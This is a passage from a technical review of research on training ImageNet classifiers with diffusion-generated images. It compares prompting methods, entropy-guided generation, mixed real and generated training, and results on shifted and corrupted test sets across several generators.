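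These images therefore show what happens when prompts move generated images closer to ImageNet, and are not a clean test of what a generator can do without real data. With one million Stable Diffusion images at the same guidance scale, replacing class names with captions raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.3% on ImageNet-V2 and from 5.0% to 7.2% on ImageNet-A. Captions lowered accuracy from 23.0% to 19.5% on sketches and from 41.0% to 35.7% on ImageNet-R. The likely reason for these drops, as with Bansal and Grover's fine-tuned generator, is that imitating ImageNet more closely leaves fewer renditions in the training set.

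At 64 million images, the disadvantage of captions on renditions had nearly disappeared. Models trained on images generated from captions scored within a point of those trained on images generated from class names on both sketches and ImageNet-R, and still led by 9 points on ImageNet-V2 and 6.6 on ImageNet-A. This may be because a set of 64 million caption-based images contains many renditions even if they are a small share of it. That would fit the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that a model trained on more natural images needs fewer renditions, but nobody has counted the renditions in these sets.

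### Steering the generator towards harder images

Most of the images in a very large generated set may teach the classifier little, because it already recognises them. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* addresses this by making new images only when the classifier stops improving, and by making them hard for that classifier. The method, called Deliberate Practice, works as follows:

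1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates an initial set of images from class names, and a vision transformer starts training on it.
2. At regular intervals, the program measures the classifier's accuracy on real validation photographs.
3. If accuracy has not improved for a set number of checks, Stable Diffusion generates a new batch of images that the current classifier finds uncertain.
4. The new images join the old ones and training resumes. The cycle repeats until a final phase, in which the learning rate falls and no new images arrive.

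The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the classifier's prediction:

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y, and the sum runs over all classes. H is zero if the classifier is certain of one class. With 1,000 classes it reaches its maximum, about 6.9, if the classifier considers all of them equally likely.

To raise H, the method changes how Stable Diffusion removes noise. At each step the program estimates from the unfinished image what the final picture will look like, and passes this estimate to the classifier. It then calculates how a small change to the image would affect H, and adds that direction to the usual one:

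direction of the step = usual direction + ω × gradient of H

The usual direction keeps the picture close to the prompt, while the second term pushes it towards pictures that confuse the classifier. With ω = 0, the generator works normally. For "school bus", the early additions often had odd colours or were greyscale, and later ones showed unusual shapes and viewpoints.

A simpler way to get hard images is to generate a large pool and keep only those the classifier is most uncertain about. The team tried this with 100 classes, choosing 130,000 images from pools of up to 2.4 million. Steering the generator takes 1.82 times as long per image as ordinary generation, but it needed only about a fifth of the compute overall because no images are discarded. With both methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell as the classifier's uncertainty about the images increased. The team attributes the fall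 to harmful outliers. Entropy doesn't distinguish a picture that shows a school bus from behind from one that doesn't show a school bus at all, since the classifier can be uncertain about either.

The paper also has a mathematical model of why hard examples help, in which a linear classifier is trained only on the random points close to a decision boundary. The model predicts higher accuracy from the same number of examples, up to a limit, and that the selection must change as the classifier's own boundary moves. But it assumes that every point has the correct label, even near the boundary. Generated images may not match their labels, and those that confuse a classifier may be the most likely to show the wrong thing.

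With the same number of training steps, the method needed far fewer images than training on a fixed set. On the 1,000-class validation set, 640,000 images gave better results than a fixed set of 13 million. However, this comparison covers only ordinary photographs, and the method used the same validation photographs to decide when to add images.

Those decisions require 50,000 labelled photographs. The classifier never learns from them directly, so this still counts as generated-only training, but someone with no labelled photographs could not use the method as described. To check whether the repeated measurements had inflated the validation score, the team tested the final classifiers on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, which these classifiers had not used. The classifiers scored slightly higher there (55.7% against 55.1% for the largest set), so there is no sign of inflation.

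### Harder generated images and hard photographs

The next table compares results in percent for Deliberate Practice and a vision transformer that the same team trained on the ImageNet photographs. The last two rows repeat Fan and colleagues' results for a classifier trained on images generated from class names, the type of prompt Deliberate Practice also uses, and for one trained on photographs.

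| Training images | Millions | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.3 | 70.9 | 32.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| Deliberate Practice | 6.5 | 48.5 | 34.7 | 56.0 | 12.3 |
| Deliberate Practice | 9.1 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 57.2 | 13.4 |
| Photographs (Fan and colleagues) | 1.3 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| Class names (Fan and colleagues) | 64 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |

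The classifier trained on 9.1 million generated images beats the one trained on photographs by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R and by 3.5 points on sketches. It is 21.6 points behind on ImageNet-V2, and its score on ImageNet-A is less than half that of the classifier trained on photographs.

The ImageNet-A results don't show whether the harder images help with hard photographs. The 13.4% accuracy is 4 points higher than Fan and colleagues achieved with seven times as many images, but the two teams also trained differently. Their classifiers trained on the same photographs differ by 10.7 points on this benchmark (29.4% against 18.7%), so the difference in training method could easily account for the 4 points.

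One rough correction is to divide each generated-only score by the score of the same team's classifier trained on photographs. Deliberate Practice then does better than Fan and colleagues' classifier on ImageNet-V2 (70% against 67%), sketches (111% against 104%) and ImageNet-R (128% against 124%), but slightly worse on ImageNet-A (46% against 50%). By this measure, training on hard generated images helped slightly on all of these test sets except ImageNet-A, which consists of hard photographs.

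The results with 100 classes are less clear. Deliberate Practice reached 66.3% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 76.4% for training on photographs. On ImageNet-A, it reached 77% of its baseline's accuracy. In the earlier experiment by Sariyildiz and colleagues, training on the largest generated set reached 67% of its baseline's accuracy on ImageNet-A, but training on a smaller set with random backgrounds reached 86%. The three ImageNet-A figures are based on the 15 classes that it shares with ImageNet-100.

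A direct test would train the same network identically on ordinary and steered images, then score both versions on ImageNet-A. The paper reports such comparisons for the validation set but not for the shifted sets. There is also reason to expect little transfer. The method looks for images that Stable Diffusion can generate and that confuse a classifier trained on its output. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that confused classifiers trained on ImageNet, and the two kinds of difficulty need not overlap.

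### Adding images from a fine-tuned generator

In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) tested mixed training with a fine-tuned generator. They used Imagen, which makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and then enlarges it in two stages, to 256 and 1,024 pixels. They fine-tuned the first model and the first enlarging stage on the ImageNet training photographs, with short class names as prompts. To keep the pictures varied, they lowered the guidance scale to 1.25 for the first model and 1.0 for the enlarging stages.

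Fine-tuning the generator made its images much better substitutes for ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained only on 1.2 million of them scored 69.2% on the validation set, compared with 73.1% for one trained the same way on photographs. In Fan and colleagues' comparison of 1.3-million-image sets from unmodified generators, no classifier exceeded 61.5%. Images of 1,024 pixels produced a better classifier than images of 256 pixels (69.2% against 65.0%), although the team shrank both to the same size before training. The team has no firm explanation for the difference.

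Adding these 1.2 million images to the photographs raised validation accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points for all 12 tested combinations of network and input size. Bansal and Grover had found no change with Stable Diffusion images. Adding still more generated images reversed the gain. The table shows the validation accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million photographs and varying numbers of generated images.

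| Generated images added (millions) | 256 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.39 | 76.39 |
| 1.2 | 77.61 | 78.12 |
| 2.4 | 77.16 | 77.48 |
| 3.6 | 76.52 | 76.75 |
| 4.8 | 76.09 | 76.34 |
| 6.0 | 75.81 | 75.87 |
| 10.8 | 75.04 | 73.70 |

Accuracy was highest with equal numbers of photographs and generated images. With 4.8 million generated images, it was the same as or slightly below that of the classifier trained on photographs alone, and with 10.8 million it was up to 2.7 points below. The gain at equal numbers and the loss at 10.8 million were both greatest for the larger images.

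With images of only 64×64 pixels, accuracy kept rising as the number of generated images grew to 10.8 million. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small photographs contain less information, which leaves more for generated images to add, and that bias in the generator may begin to show at higher resolutions. If the generator always renders some detail wrongly, a classifier trained on nine generated images for every photograph will learn the error, but a 64×64 image may be too coarse to contain that detail.

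Azizi and colleagues did not test on any distribution-shifted test sets. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and Grover's fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, whose images brought almost none of the usual gain on renditions. Fine-tuned Imagen would probably also help mainly on photographs like ImageNet's, but this is a guess based on a different generator.

### Adding images with varied contexts and styles

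Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify, Don’t Fine-Tune*, blame the decline on fine-tuning. In their view, a generator trained on ImageNet repeats ImageNet's layouts and backgrounds, and a classifier trained on millions of its images overfits to them. They therefore left their generator, a recent latent diffusion model, unmodified, and put the variety into the prompts with help from the language model GPT-3.5:

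- For each class name, the language model lists possible meanings. CLIP compares each meaning with the real training photographs of the class, and the best match goes into the prompt. For "crane", this selects the long-legged bird instead of the machine.
- The language model writes 600 descriptions per class, each with a foreground, a background, lighting and a camera angle. One begins with a leopard "drinking from a river" and ends with harsh daylight and a wide shot. These prompts ask for photographs.
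- For half of the generated images, one of 60 art styles replaces the word "photograph" in these prompts.

The styles include sketches, paintings, cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, tattoos, origami and sculpture. They include seven of the 15 search terms that Hendrycks and colleagues list for ImageNet-R, fewer than the CLIP templates do, and they don't include toys or plush objects.

The training method also differs from that of Azizi and colleagues. Each batch contains roughly equal numbers of photographs and generated images, however large the generated set is, and errors on generated images count 0.6 times as much as errors on photographs. In the ResNets, photographs and generated images pass through separate batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the network's internal signals using their average and spread, which differ between the two kinds of image.

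With these changes, the validation accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose until the generated set reached 7.2 million images, six times the number of photographs. It then stayed about level up to 12 million.

### Why one experiment declined and the other did not

The contrast does not prove that fine-tuning caused the decline, because a falling share of photographs could explain much of it. In the experiment by Azizi and colleagues, photographs fell from a half to a tenth of the training set as the generated set grew. Yu and colleagues kept photographs at about half of every batch, and accuracy fell when they raised the share of generated images from 50% to 70%.

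Yu and colleagues' test of plain prompts also suggests that the decline can be avoided without varied prompts. They used "a photo of a" with the class name, kept the separate normalisation, and added between 1.2 and 6 million images. Validation accuracy stayed around 78% or higher, compared with 76.7% for photographs alone. Varied prompts gave higher accuracy than plain ones, and the gap widened as more images were added. Isolating the effect of fine-tuning would require training on images from a fine-tuned generator with equal shares in every batch. Yu and colleagues could not do this with Imagen because neither the fine-tuned model nor its images are public.

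Generated images also add less accuracy on ordinary test photographs when there are more real photographs to train on. With 100 real photographs per class, adding 2.4 million of Yu and colleagues' images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.8% to 61.0%. With 500 per class, adding them raised it from 68.0% to 73.1%. Fan and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained CLIP models on captioned web pictures, showing the model either the original picture or a generated one for each caption. With a million captions, the mixture raised ImageNet accuracy from 3.8% to 9.4%. With 371 million, accuracy was 66.6% with the mixture and 66.8% with real pictures alone.

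### Gains on the shifted test sets

Yu and colleagues tested their mixed classifiers on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 trained with 7.2 million generated images and for DeiT-B, a larger vision transformer, trained with 2.4 million.

| Test set | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, mixed | Change | DeiT-B, photographs | DeiT-B, mixed | Change |
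|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 76.74 | 79.27 | +2.53 | 81.79 | 82.99 | +1.20 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.20 | 75.09 | +2.89 | 77.35 | 79.16 | +1.81 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.01 | 32.56 | +7.55 | 36.31 | 47.65 | +11.34 |
| ImageNet-R | 24.55 | 30.32 | +5.77 | 34.47 | 44.14 | +9.67 |

Unlike Bansal and Grover's classifier, these gained on ImageNet-V2. The ResNet-50's gain there is about what Recht and colleagues' line predicts from its better validation accuracy. The generated images made this classifier better at ordinary photographs in general, and there is no sign of extra robustness to new ones. (The 72.2% for photographs alone is too high for MatchedFrequency, so the results probably come from an easier variant or an average.)

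As in earlier mixed training, accuracy rises much more on sketches and renditions than on the validation set, and much of the gain comes from art styles in the prompts. With 2.4 million generated images, prompts that asked only for photographs in varied contexts raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.7 points on sketches and 2.4 on ImageNet-R. Prompts that added art styles raised it by 5.4 and 5.1 points. On ImageNet-V2, the two kinds of prompt gave almost the same accuracy, 74.0% and 73.9%.

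Adding more images helped less than choosing the right prompts. Increasing the number of generated images from 2.4 million to 7.2 million, half of them in art styles, added a further 2.2 points on sketches and 0.9 on ImageNet-R. Bansal and Grover gained 15 points on sketches with 1.3 million images, twice as much as Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 did with 7.2 million.

The separate normalisation layers may be one reason for the smaller gain. If the classifier uses the photograph layers for every test picture, it processes sketches with settings it never used for generated sketches. The three vision transformers that Yu and colleagues tested have no such layers, and each gained at least 10 points on sketches, while the three ResNets gained between 3.6 and 7.6. Scoring the ResNets on sketches with the layers used for generated images would test this explanation.

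### The low scores on ImageNet-R

Yu and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained on photographs scores 24.6% on ImageNet-R, whereas other studies report about 36.2% for this network. Yu and colleagues most likely let the classifier choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 200 in the test set. They do not state this, but their other scores suggest it.

Only this classifier's ImageNet-R score is out of line. It scores 25.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, close to the 24.1% that Sariyildiz and colleagues list for the standard ResNet-50. A generally weak classifier would have done badly on sketches too. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so there is no choice of scoring method.

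All six networks that Yu and colleagues trained on photographs show the same pattern, scoring 0.5 to 2.7 points lower on ImageNet-R than on sketches. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues and those with Deliberate Practice, vision transformers trained on photographs scored 11 or 12 points higher on ImageNet-R than on sketches. The results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with a difference in scoring, which would shift every network in the same direction.

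The scoring method could explain the whole difference of 11.6 points if, for about 3,500 of the 30,000 renditions, the ResNet-50 ranked the correct class first among the 200 but scored a class outside them higher. That is plausible with 800 other classes. Scoring the same network both ways would show whether this happens. Until then, the gain of 5.8 points on ImageNet-R is not comparable with Bansal and Grover's 14, and it could be larger or smaller with 200 classes.

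Yu and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, although their prompts are unusually relevant to both. The prompts vary the background, which improved results on ImageNet-A in the 100-class experiment by Sariyildiz and colleagues. They also vary the camera angle, as ObjectNet does. It would be best to test classifiers trained on images from the prompts that asked only for photographs, because added art styles could not then explain any gain on hard photographs.

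## Accuracy on blurred, noisy and compressed images

Classifiers trained only on generated images usually do badly on corrupted photographs. In the broadest comparison, a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 14% accuracy over ten corruptions, while one trained on photographs averaged 53%. Much of that gap comes from the first classifier's low accuracy on clean photographs. But some of it is specific to training on generated images, because an image-text model trained on them does worse on corrupted images than a model trained on real images with the same accuracy on clean ones. The reason is still uncertain.

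### The models and the ten corruptions

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested finished models from other groups. They compared three kinds:

- Supervised classifiers learn directly from labelled images. The two generated-only ones are a ResNet-50 from Sariyildiz and colleagues and a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, from Fan and colleagues.
- Self-supervised models learn image features without class labels. SynCLR learns them from 600 million images that a generator made from captions written by a language model. Singh and colleagues then fitted a final layer on real ImageNet photographs, as they did for the self-supervised models trained on real images: MoCo v3, MAE and DINOv2.
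- Image-text models learn to match pictures with captions. SynCLIP, also from Fan and colleagues, learned from 371 million generated images, and the CLIP model used for comparison learned from 400 million real ones. Neither received any training on ImageNet labels.

Five of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C: shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five come from ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that account for scene depth. These five are blur from focusing too near, blur from focusing too far, fog, and motion blur from a camera moving sideways or forwards. The team didn't test the rest because it had limited time and computing resources.

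The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. The last column is the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps on corrupted images.

| Model | Training images | Millions | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 1.2 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 1.2 | 42.9 | 14.4 | 33.5 |
| ViT-B | Real | 1.2 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT-B | Generated | 16 | 51.0 | 25.4 | 49.8 |
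| MoCo v3 | Real | 1.2 | 76.7 | 54.3 | 70.8 |
| MAE | Real | 1.2 | 67.6 | 34.5 | 51.0 |
| DINOv2 | Real | 142 | 84.5 | 70.9 | 83.9 |
| SynCLR | Generated | 600 | 80.5 | 49.9 | 62.0 |
| CLIP | Real | 400 | 68.3 | 45.6 | 66.8 |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 371 | 55.1 | 23.5 | 42.6 |

Among models trained on generated images, SynCLR comes closest to its counterparts trained on real images. On corrupted images, it is 4.4 points behind MoCo v3 but 21 points behind DINOv2, which learned from a quarter as many images. It is also well ahead of MAE, so training on real photographs does not guarantee good results on corrupted ones, and the training method matters too.

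### What the relative score measures

Singh and colleagues call the share in the last column relative accuracy:

relative score = average accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images

The ranking of models can depend on the measure used. SynCLR is more accurate than CLIP on corrupted images (49.9% against 45.6%), but it keeps a smaller share of its clean-image accuracy (62.0% against 66.8%).

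The score also helps separate the effects of clean accuracy and sensitivity to corruption on the gap between two models. If the generated-only ResNet-50 had kept 66% of its clean accuracy, as the real-trained one did, it would have scored about 28% on corrupted images. By this estimate, its lower accuracy on clean photographs accounts for about 25 of the 39 points between them, and its greater sensitivity to corruption accounts for the other 14. For SynCLIP, about 9 of the 22 points come from clean accuracy and 13 from sensitivity.

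The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy tends to make weak classifiers look less robust. Suppose a corruption divides every classifier's odds of a correct answer by three. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy then falls to 57%, so it keeps 71% of its clean accuracy. One with 40% falls to 18% and keeps only 45%.

The next table applies this idea to the models trained only on generated images. Each expected accuracy assumes that corruption divides the model's odds of being correct by the same factor as it does for a comparable model trained on real images (MoCo v3 for SynCLR). All figures are in percent.

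| Generated-only model | ImageNet-C, expected | ImageNet-C, actual | ImageNet-3DCC, expected | ImageNet-3DCC, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14.7 | 6.4 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| ViT-B | 23.9 | 21.6 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| SynCLR | 56.1 | 40.4 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| SynCLIP | 28.0 | 17.4 | 36.9 | 29.7 |

The calculation is rough, since each row relies on a single comparison model and treats five corruptions as one, but it changes the conclusion about the supervised classifiers. On the depth-aware corruptions, both do about as well as expected from their clean accuracy. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, the ViT-B is only slightly below its expected accuracy, while the other three models are 8 to 16 points below theirs.

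### Differences between corruptions

The ResNet-50 trained only on generated images scores 27.3% under near-focus blur (64% of its clean accuracy) and 5.1% under shot noise (12%). Shot noise is the most harmful of all ten corruptions for this model, but the mildest of the five ImageNet-C corruptions for the ResNet-50 trained on real images, which scores 56.3% under it.

Not all classifiers trained on generated images are this sensitive to noise. The ViT-B trained only on generated images scores 29.0% under shot noise, which is 57% of its clean accuracy and its best result on the ImageNet-C corruptions. A lack of noise in generated images therefore cannot fully explain the ResNet-50's steep drop in accuracy. The ViT-B also has a different architecture, a different training method and 13 times as many training images, and any of these differences could have made it less sensitive to noise.

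Both halves of the test include motion blur, so the difference between them is not simply noise versus blur. The generated-only ResNet-50 scores 5.6% on the ImageNet-C version of motion blur and 19.4% on the sideways depth-aware version, while the real-trained one scores 47.6% and 54.3%. The ImageNet-C version is harder for both classifiers, but much more so for the generated-only one.

SynCLR shows the same split. It beats MoCo v3 on four of the five depth-aware corruptions but loses to it by 6 to 14 points on all five from ImageNet-C. Compared with the ResNet-50 trained on real images, which has almost the same clean accuracy, SynCLR is 1.6 points ahead on the depth-aware corruptions and 7.7 points behind on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

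### Better prompts and real images

In another comparison, Singh and colleagues used only the five ImageNet-C corruptions to test versions of the ViT-B trained on images from different prompts. The table gives relative scores in percent.

| Prompts | 1 million images | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 39 | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Class names with captions | 37 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
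| 80 CLIP templates | 44 | 51 | 54 | 54 |

With 16 million images, using templates instead of class names raised the relative score from 42% to 54% and clean accuracy from 51% to 55%, so accuracy on corrupted images rose from about 21% to 30%. One million images from templates gave a slightly better relative score than 16 million from class names. The ViT-B trained on photographs has a relative score of 65% on these corruptions, so the templates closed about half of the gap.

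Singh and colleagues credit the variety that more descriptive prompts produce. This does not explain why captions, which describe whole scenes, helped so much less than the templates. The templates may have helped because eight of the 80 that Bansal and Grover list are prompts for a blurry, pixelated, low-resolution or "jpeg corrupted" photograph. If Fan and colleagues used the templates equally often, a tenth of the training images came from such prompts. Separate scores for each corruption would help test this, since none of the templates mentions noise or snow. The many renditions among the images may also have contributed.

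Real images made a larger difference to SynCLIP. Fan and colleagues had trained versions of it on real images, on generated images, and on a random mixture of the two, using the same total number of images each time. The relative scores again cover the five ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images | 64 million | 128 million | 256 million | 371 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 44 | 46 | 51 | 52 |
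| Generated | 29 | 28 | 31 | 31 |
| Mixed | 46 | 48 | 52 | 52 |

At the largest size, mixing real and generated images raised the score from 31% to 52%, the same as with real images alone. At the smaller sizes, the mixture scored one or two points higher than real images alone. Adding more generated images without real ones helped very little.

These versions also allow the fairest comparison of real and generated images. The model trained on 64 million real images and the one trained on 371 million generated images both have a clean accuracy of 55%. On corrupted images, the first has an accuracy of about 24% (44% of its clean accuracy) and the second about 17% (31%), a difference that clean accuracy cannot explain. The same team used the same kind of training for both models, so the training recipe is a much less likely explanation here than in the comparison of finished models from different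 groups.

### Bansal and Grover's results at the highest severity

Bansal and Grover trained all their ImageNet classifiers for 40 passes through the data, with the same learning rate and batch size. At severity 5, the worst level of ImageNet-C, average accuracy was 20.5% for classifiers trained on photographs, 3.3% for those trained on generated images and 21.75% for those trained on both.

The low score from training on generated images is a poor measure of sensitivity to corruption. The ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images has a clean accuracy of 32.4%, against 78.4% for the one trained on real images. If corruption divides both networks' odds of a correct answer by the same factor, the first should score 3.3% on corrupted images, exactly the reported figure. The match is partly luck, because the paper does not specify which network the ImageNet-C figures describe. But it suggests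 that a difference of 17 points can arise almost entirely from low clean accuracy. The generated images came from the 80 prompt templates, including those for damaged photographs, so the result may not hold for other prompts.

Mixed training removes the large deficit, but its gain of 1.25 points over photographs alone is tiny beside its gains on sketches and renditions.

### Do real photographs already contain these flaws?

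Singh and colleagues argue that models trained only on generated images are weaker because those images currently lack the noise, blur and compression found in real datasets, which teach a model to handle such flaws. They did not test this by adding flaws to generated images or removing flawed photographs from a real training set.

Models trained on web images may have already seen damage like that in ImageNet-C, which could explain part of CLIP's advantage over SynCLIP. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. They conclude that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on such collections on unfamiliar damage.

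Flaws in the training images are a less convincing explanation for the robustness of models trained on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues say that ImageNet's training photographs don't contain the kinds of blur and noise used in ImageNet-C. Yet on corrupted images, the ResNet-50, ViT-B and MoCo v3 trained on those photographs keep between 66% and 71% of their clean accuracy, about as much as CLIP or slightly more. If flaws in the training images explain this robustness, the mild flaws in ImageNet must be enough to produce it.

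Compression is one such flaw. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that most ImageNet photographs are JPEG files with a quality setting of 96, meaning very light compression, while collections of generated images usually store them without loss. Neural networks can detect this difference. The team trained a ResNet-50 to tell ImageNet photographs from images made by the generator Midjourney, then tested it on photographs of faces. It classified 80% of them as real when they were uncompressed, 95% after light compression at a quality of 95, and all of them at a quality of 60.

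A network can detect faint traces of compression, but that doesn't show that training on lightly compressed photographs prepares it for heavy compression, let alone shot noise. An easy test would be to compress the generated images the same way as ImageNet's photographs and train again.

Generated images can also contain such flaws. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* that diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs, all with a JPEG quality of 75, reproduced the grid pattern that this compression leaves. Models trained on ImageNet, where the pattern is barely visible, did not. Whether a generator copies a flaw therefore depends on how strong and common the flaw is in its training data.

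Differences in training recipe also complicate any explanation based on the finished models. The ResNet-50 trained on real images comes from a public model library and probably had an improved recipe, since its clean accuracy is 80.1%, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Its counterpart trained only on generated images had a different recipe with its own strong augmentation. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, because changes in architecture or data can hide the effect of training. The supervised models of Singh and colleagues, however, differ in both data and recipe.

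Earlier work had linked shape bias, the tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture, to robustness against corruption. Singh and colleagues found that SynCLIP has the strongest shape bias of all their models but is among the most sensitive to corruption, so shape bias alone is not enough to protect a classifier from noise and blur. Gavrikov and Keuper found that across their 48 models, no single bias they measured, including shape bias, predicted performance on all kinds of shifted data.

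### Differences in fine detail

Another possible cause is that generated images differ from photographs in their fine detail, which is also what noise, blur and compression mostly alter. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* tests this with 200 ImageNet classes and thirteen generators. It trains ResNet-50 classifiers on real and generated images filtered to keep only coarse or only fine detail, then evaluates them on real photographs filtered the same way. The gap between training on real and on generated images was larger for fine detail. Describing each scene in the prompt improved coarse detail much more than fine detail.

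Part of the problem comes from the generator's autoencoder, which compresses pictures for the diffusion process and turns the result back into pixels. In one experiment, the team passed real photographs through the autoencoder alone and trained classifiers on the output. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on unaltered photographs and on the filtered versions.

| Training photographs | All detail | Fine detail only | Coarse detail only |
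|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through Flux's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

This evidence is unusually clean because the photographs, classes and training method stay the same. The autoencoder lowers accuracy by 14 points on fine detail and by less than two on coarse detail. But the experiment did not include corrupted photographs, and the effect on them is hard to predict, because a classifier that has learned less from real fine detail might depend on it less and so lose less accuracy when images are blurred. Testing the same four classifiers on ImageNet-C would show whether the autoencoder makes corruption more harmful.

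Generated images also have plenty of fine detail, but some of it differs from the detail in photographs. *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion images have more energy than real ones at every level of detail, although the two sets may also differ in what they show. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that diffusion models closely reproduce most spectral properties of their training images, except in some of the finest detail. Corvi and colleagues found regular patterns in the fine detail of images from every generator they examined.

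### Adding style transfer and noise

If the fine texture of generated images is the problem, replacing it should help. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) replaced it using style transfer, which keeps the objects in a picture but gives it the colours and textures of a painting. The method converts the picture into numerical features, replaces each feature's mean and spread with those of the painting, and converts the result back into an image. They used 1,000 paintings, so the same picture could look different in each pass through the data.

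The experiments used small images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, along with images generated by diffusion models trained on similar data rather than by a text-to-image model. They also tested TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen change, such as a rotation or a colour shift, to each training image. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and corrupted TinyImageNet images.

| Training images | Extra processing | Clean | Corrupted |
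|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Real | Style transfer | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| Real | TrivialAugment | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Real | Both | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| Real and generated | None | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Real and generated | Style transfer | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| Real and generated | TrivialAugment | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| Real and generated | Both | 73.1 | 48.0 |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy on corrupted images by 15 points for a classifier trained only on real images, so differences in training recipe could greatly distort comparisons between finished models. Adding generated images raised accuracy by 9 points without processing and by less than 4 points with both kinds of processing. Some of that gain may come from additional real data, because the generator used for the TinyImageNet images had been trained on ImageNet.

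Siedel and colleagues suggest that style transfer works by replacing unrealistic textures in generated images. In support, they got their best CIFAR results by applying it to generated images more often than to real ones. But style transfer also helps when every training image is real. Without TrivialAugment, it added 10 points when training on real images and only 5.5 when training on a mix of real and generated images. On CIFAR-100, it added 13 and 12 points respectively. Much of its benefit must therefore come from something other than replacing unrealistic textures, most likely from making texture in general a less reliable clue to an image's class.

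The team also trained a TinyImageNet classifier on generated images alone. It was most accurate on corrupted images when they applied style transfer to every training image. That version was almost as accurate on clean images as a classifier trained on unprocessed real images, and more accurate on corrupted ones. Training only on suitably processed generated images can therefore produce a classifier that is robust to corruption, at least when the images are small and the generator was trained on closely related photographs.

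Adding noise gave less consistent results. Siedel and colleagues combined random erasing, which blanks out parts of each image, with types of noise that do not occur in the test sets. Adding this combination to generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 0.8 points on TinyImageNet.

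## Newer image generators and retrieved real photographs

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both released in 2022. Newer generators follow prompts better and make more realistic pictures, but their images can be worse for training. With class names as prompts, a ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scores 45.5% on real photographs, while one trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, scores 9.9%. The short prompts cause part of this drop. In a separate comparison, real images from Stable Diffusion's own training data were at least as good for training as its generated images. Neither experiment used a shifted test set, so both are only indirect evidence about the earlier results.

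### Thirteen generators compared

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* compares thirteen freely available generators under the same conditions. The team picked 200 ImageNet classes at random and made 500 images per class with each generator, which gave 100,000 images per generator. The prompt was the class name and the guidance scale was 2.0. The team trained a ResNet-50 on each set, then tested it on the 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs of the same classes and on new images from the generator that had made its training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

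| Training images | Released | Real photographs | Generator's own new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5 | 51.6 |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 2023 | 10.3 | 99.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9 | 94.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2 | 77.6 |
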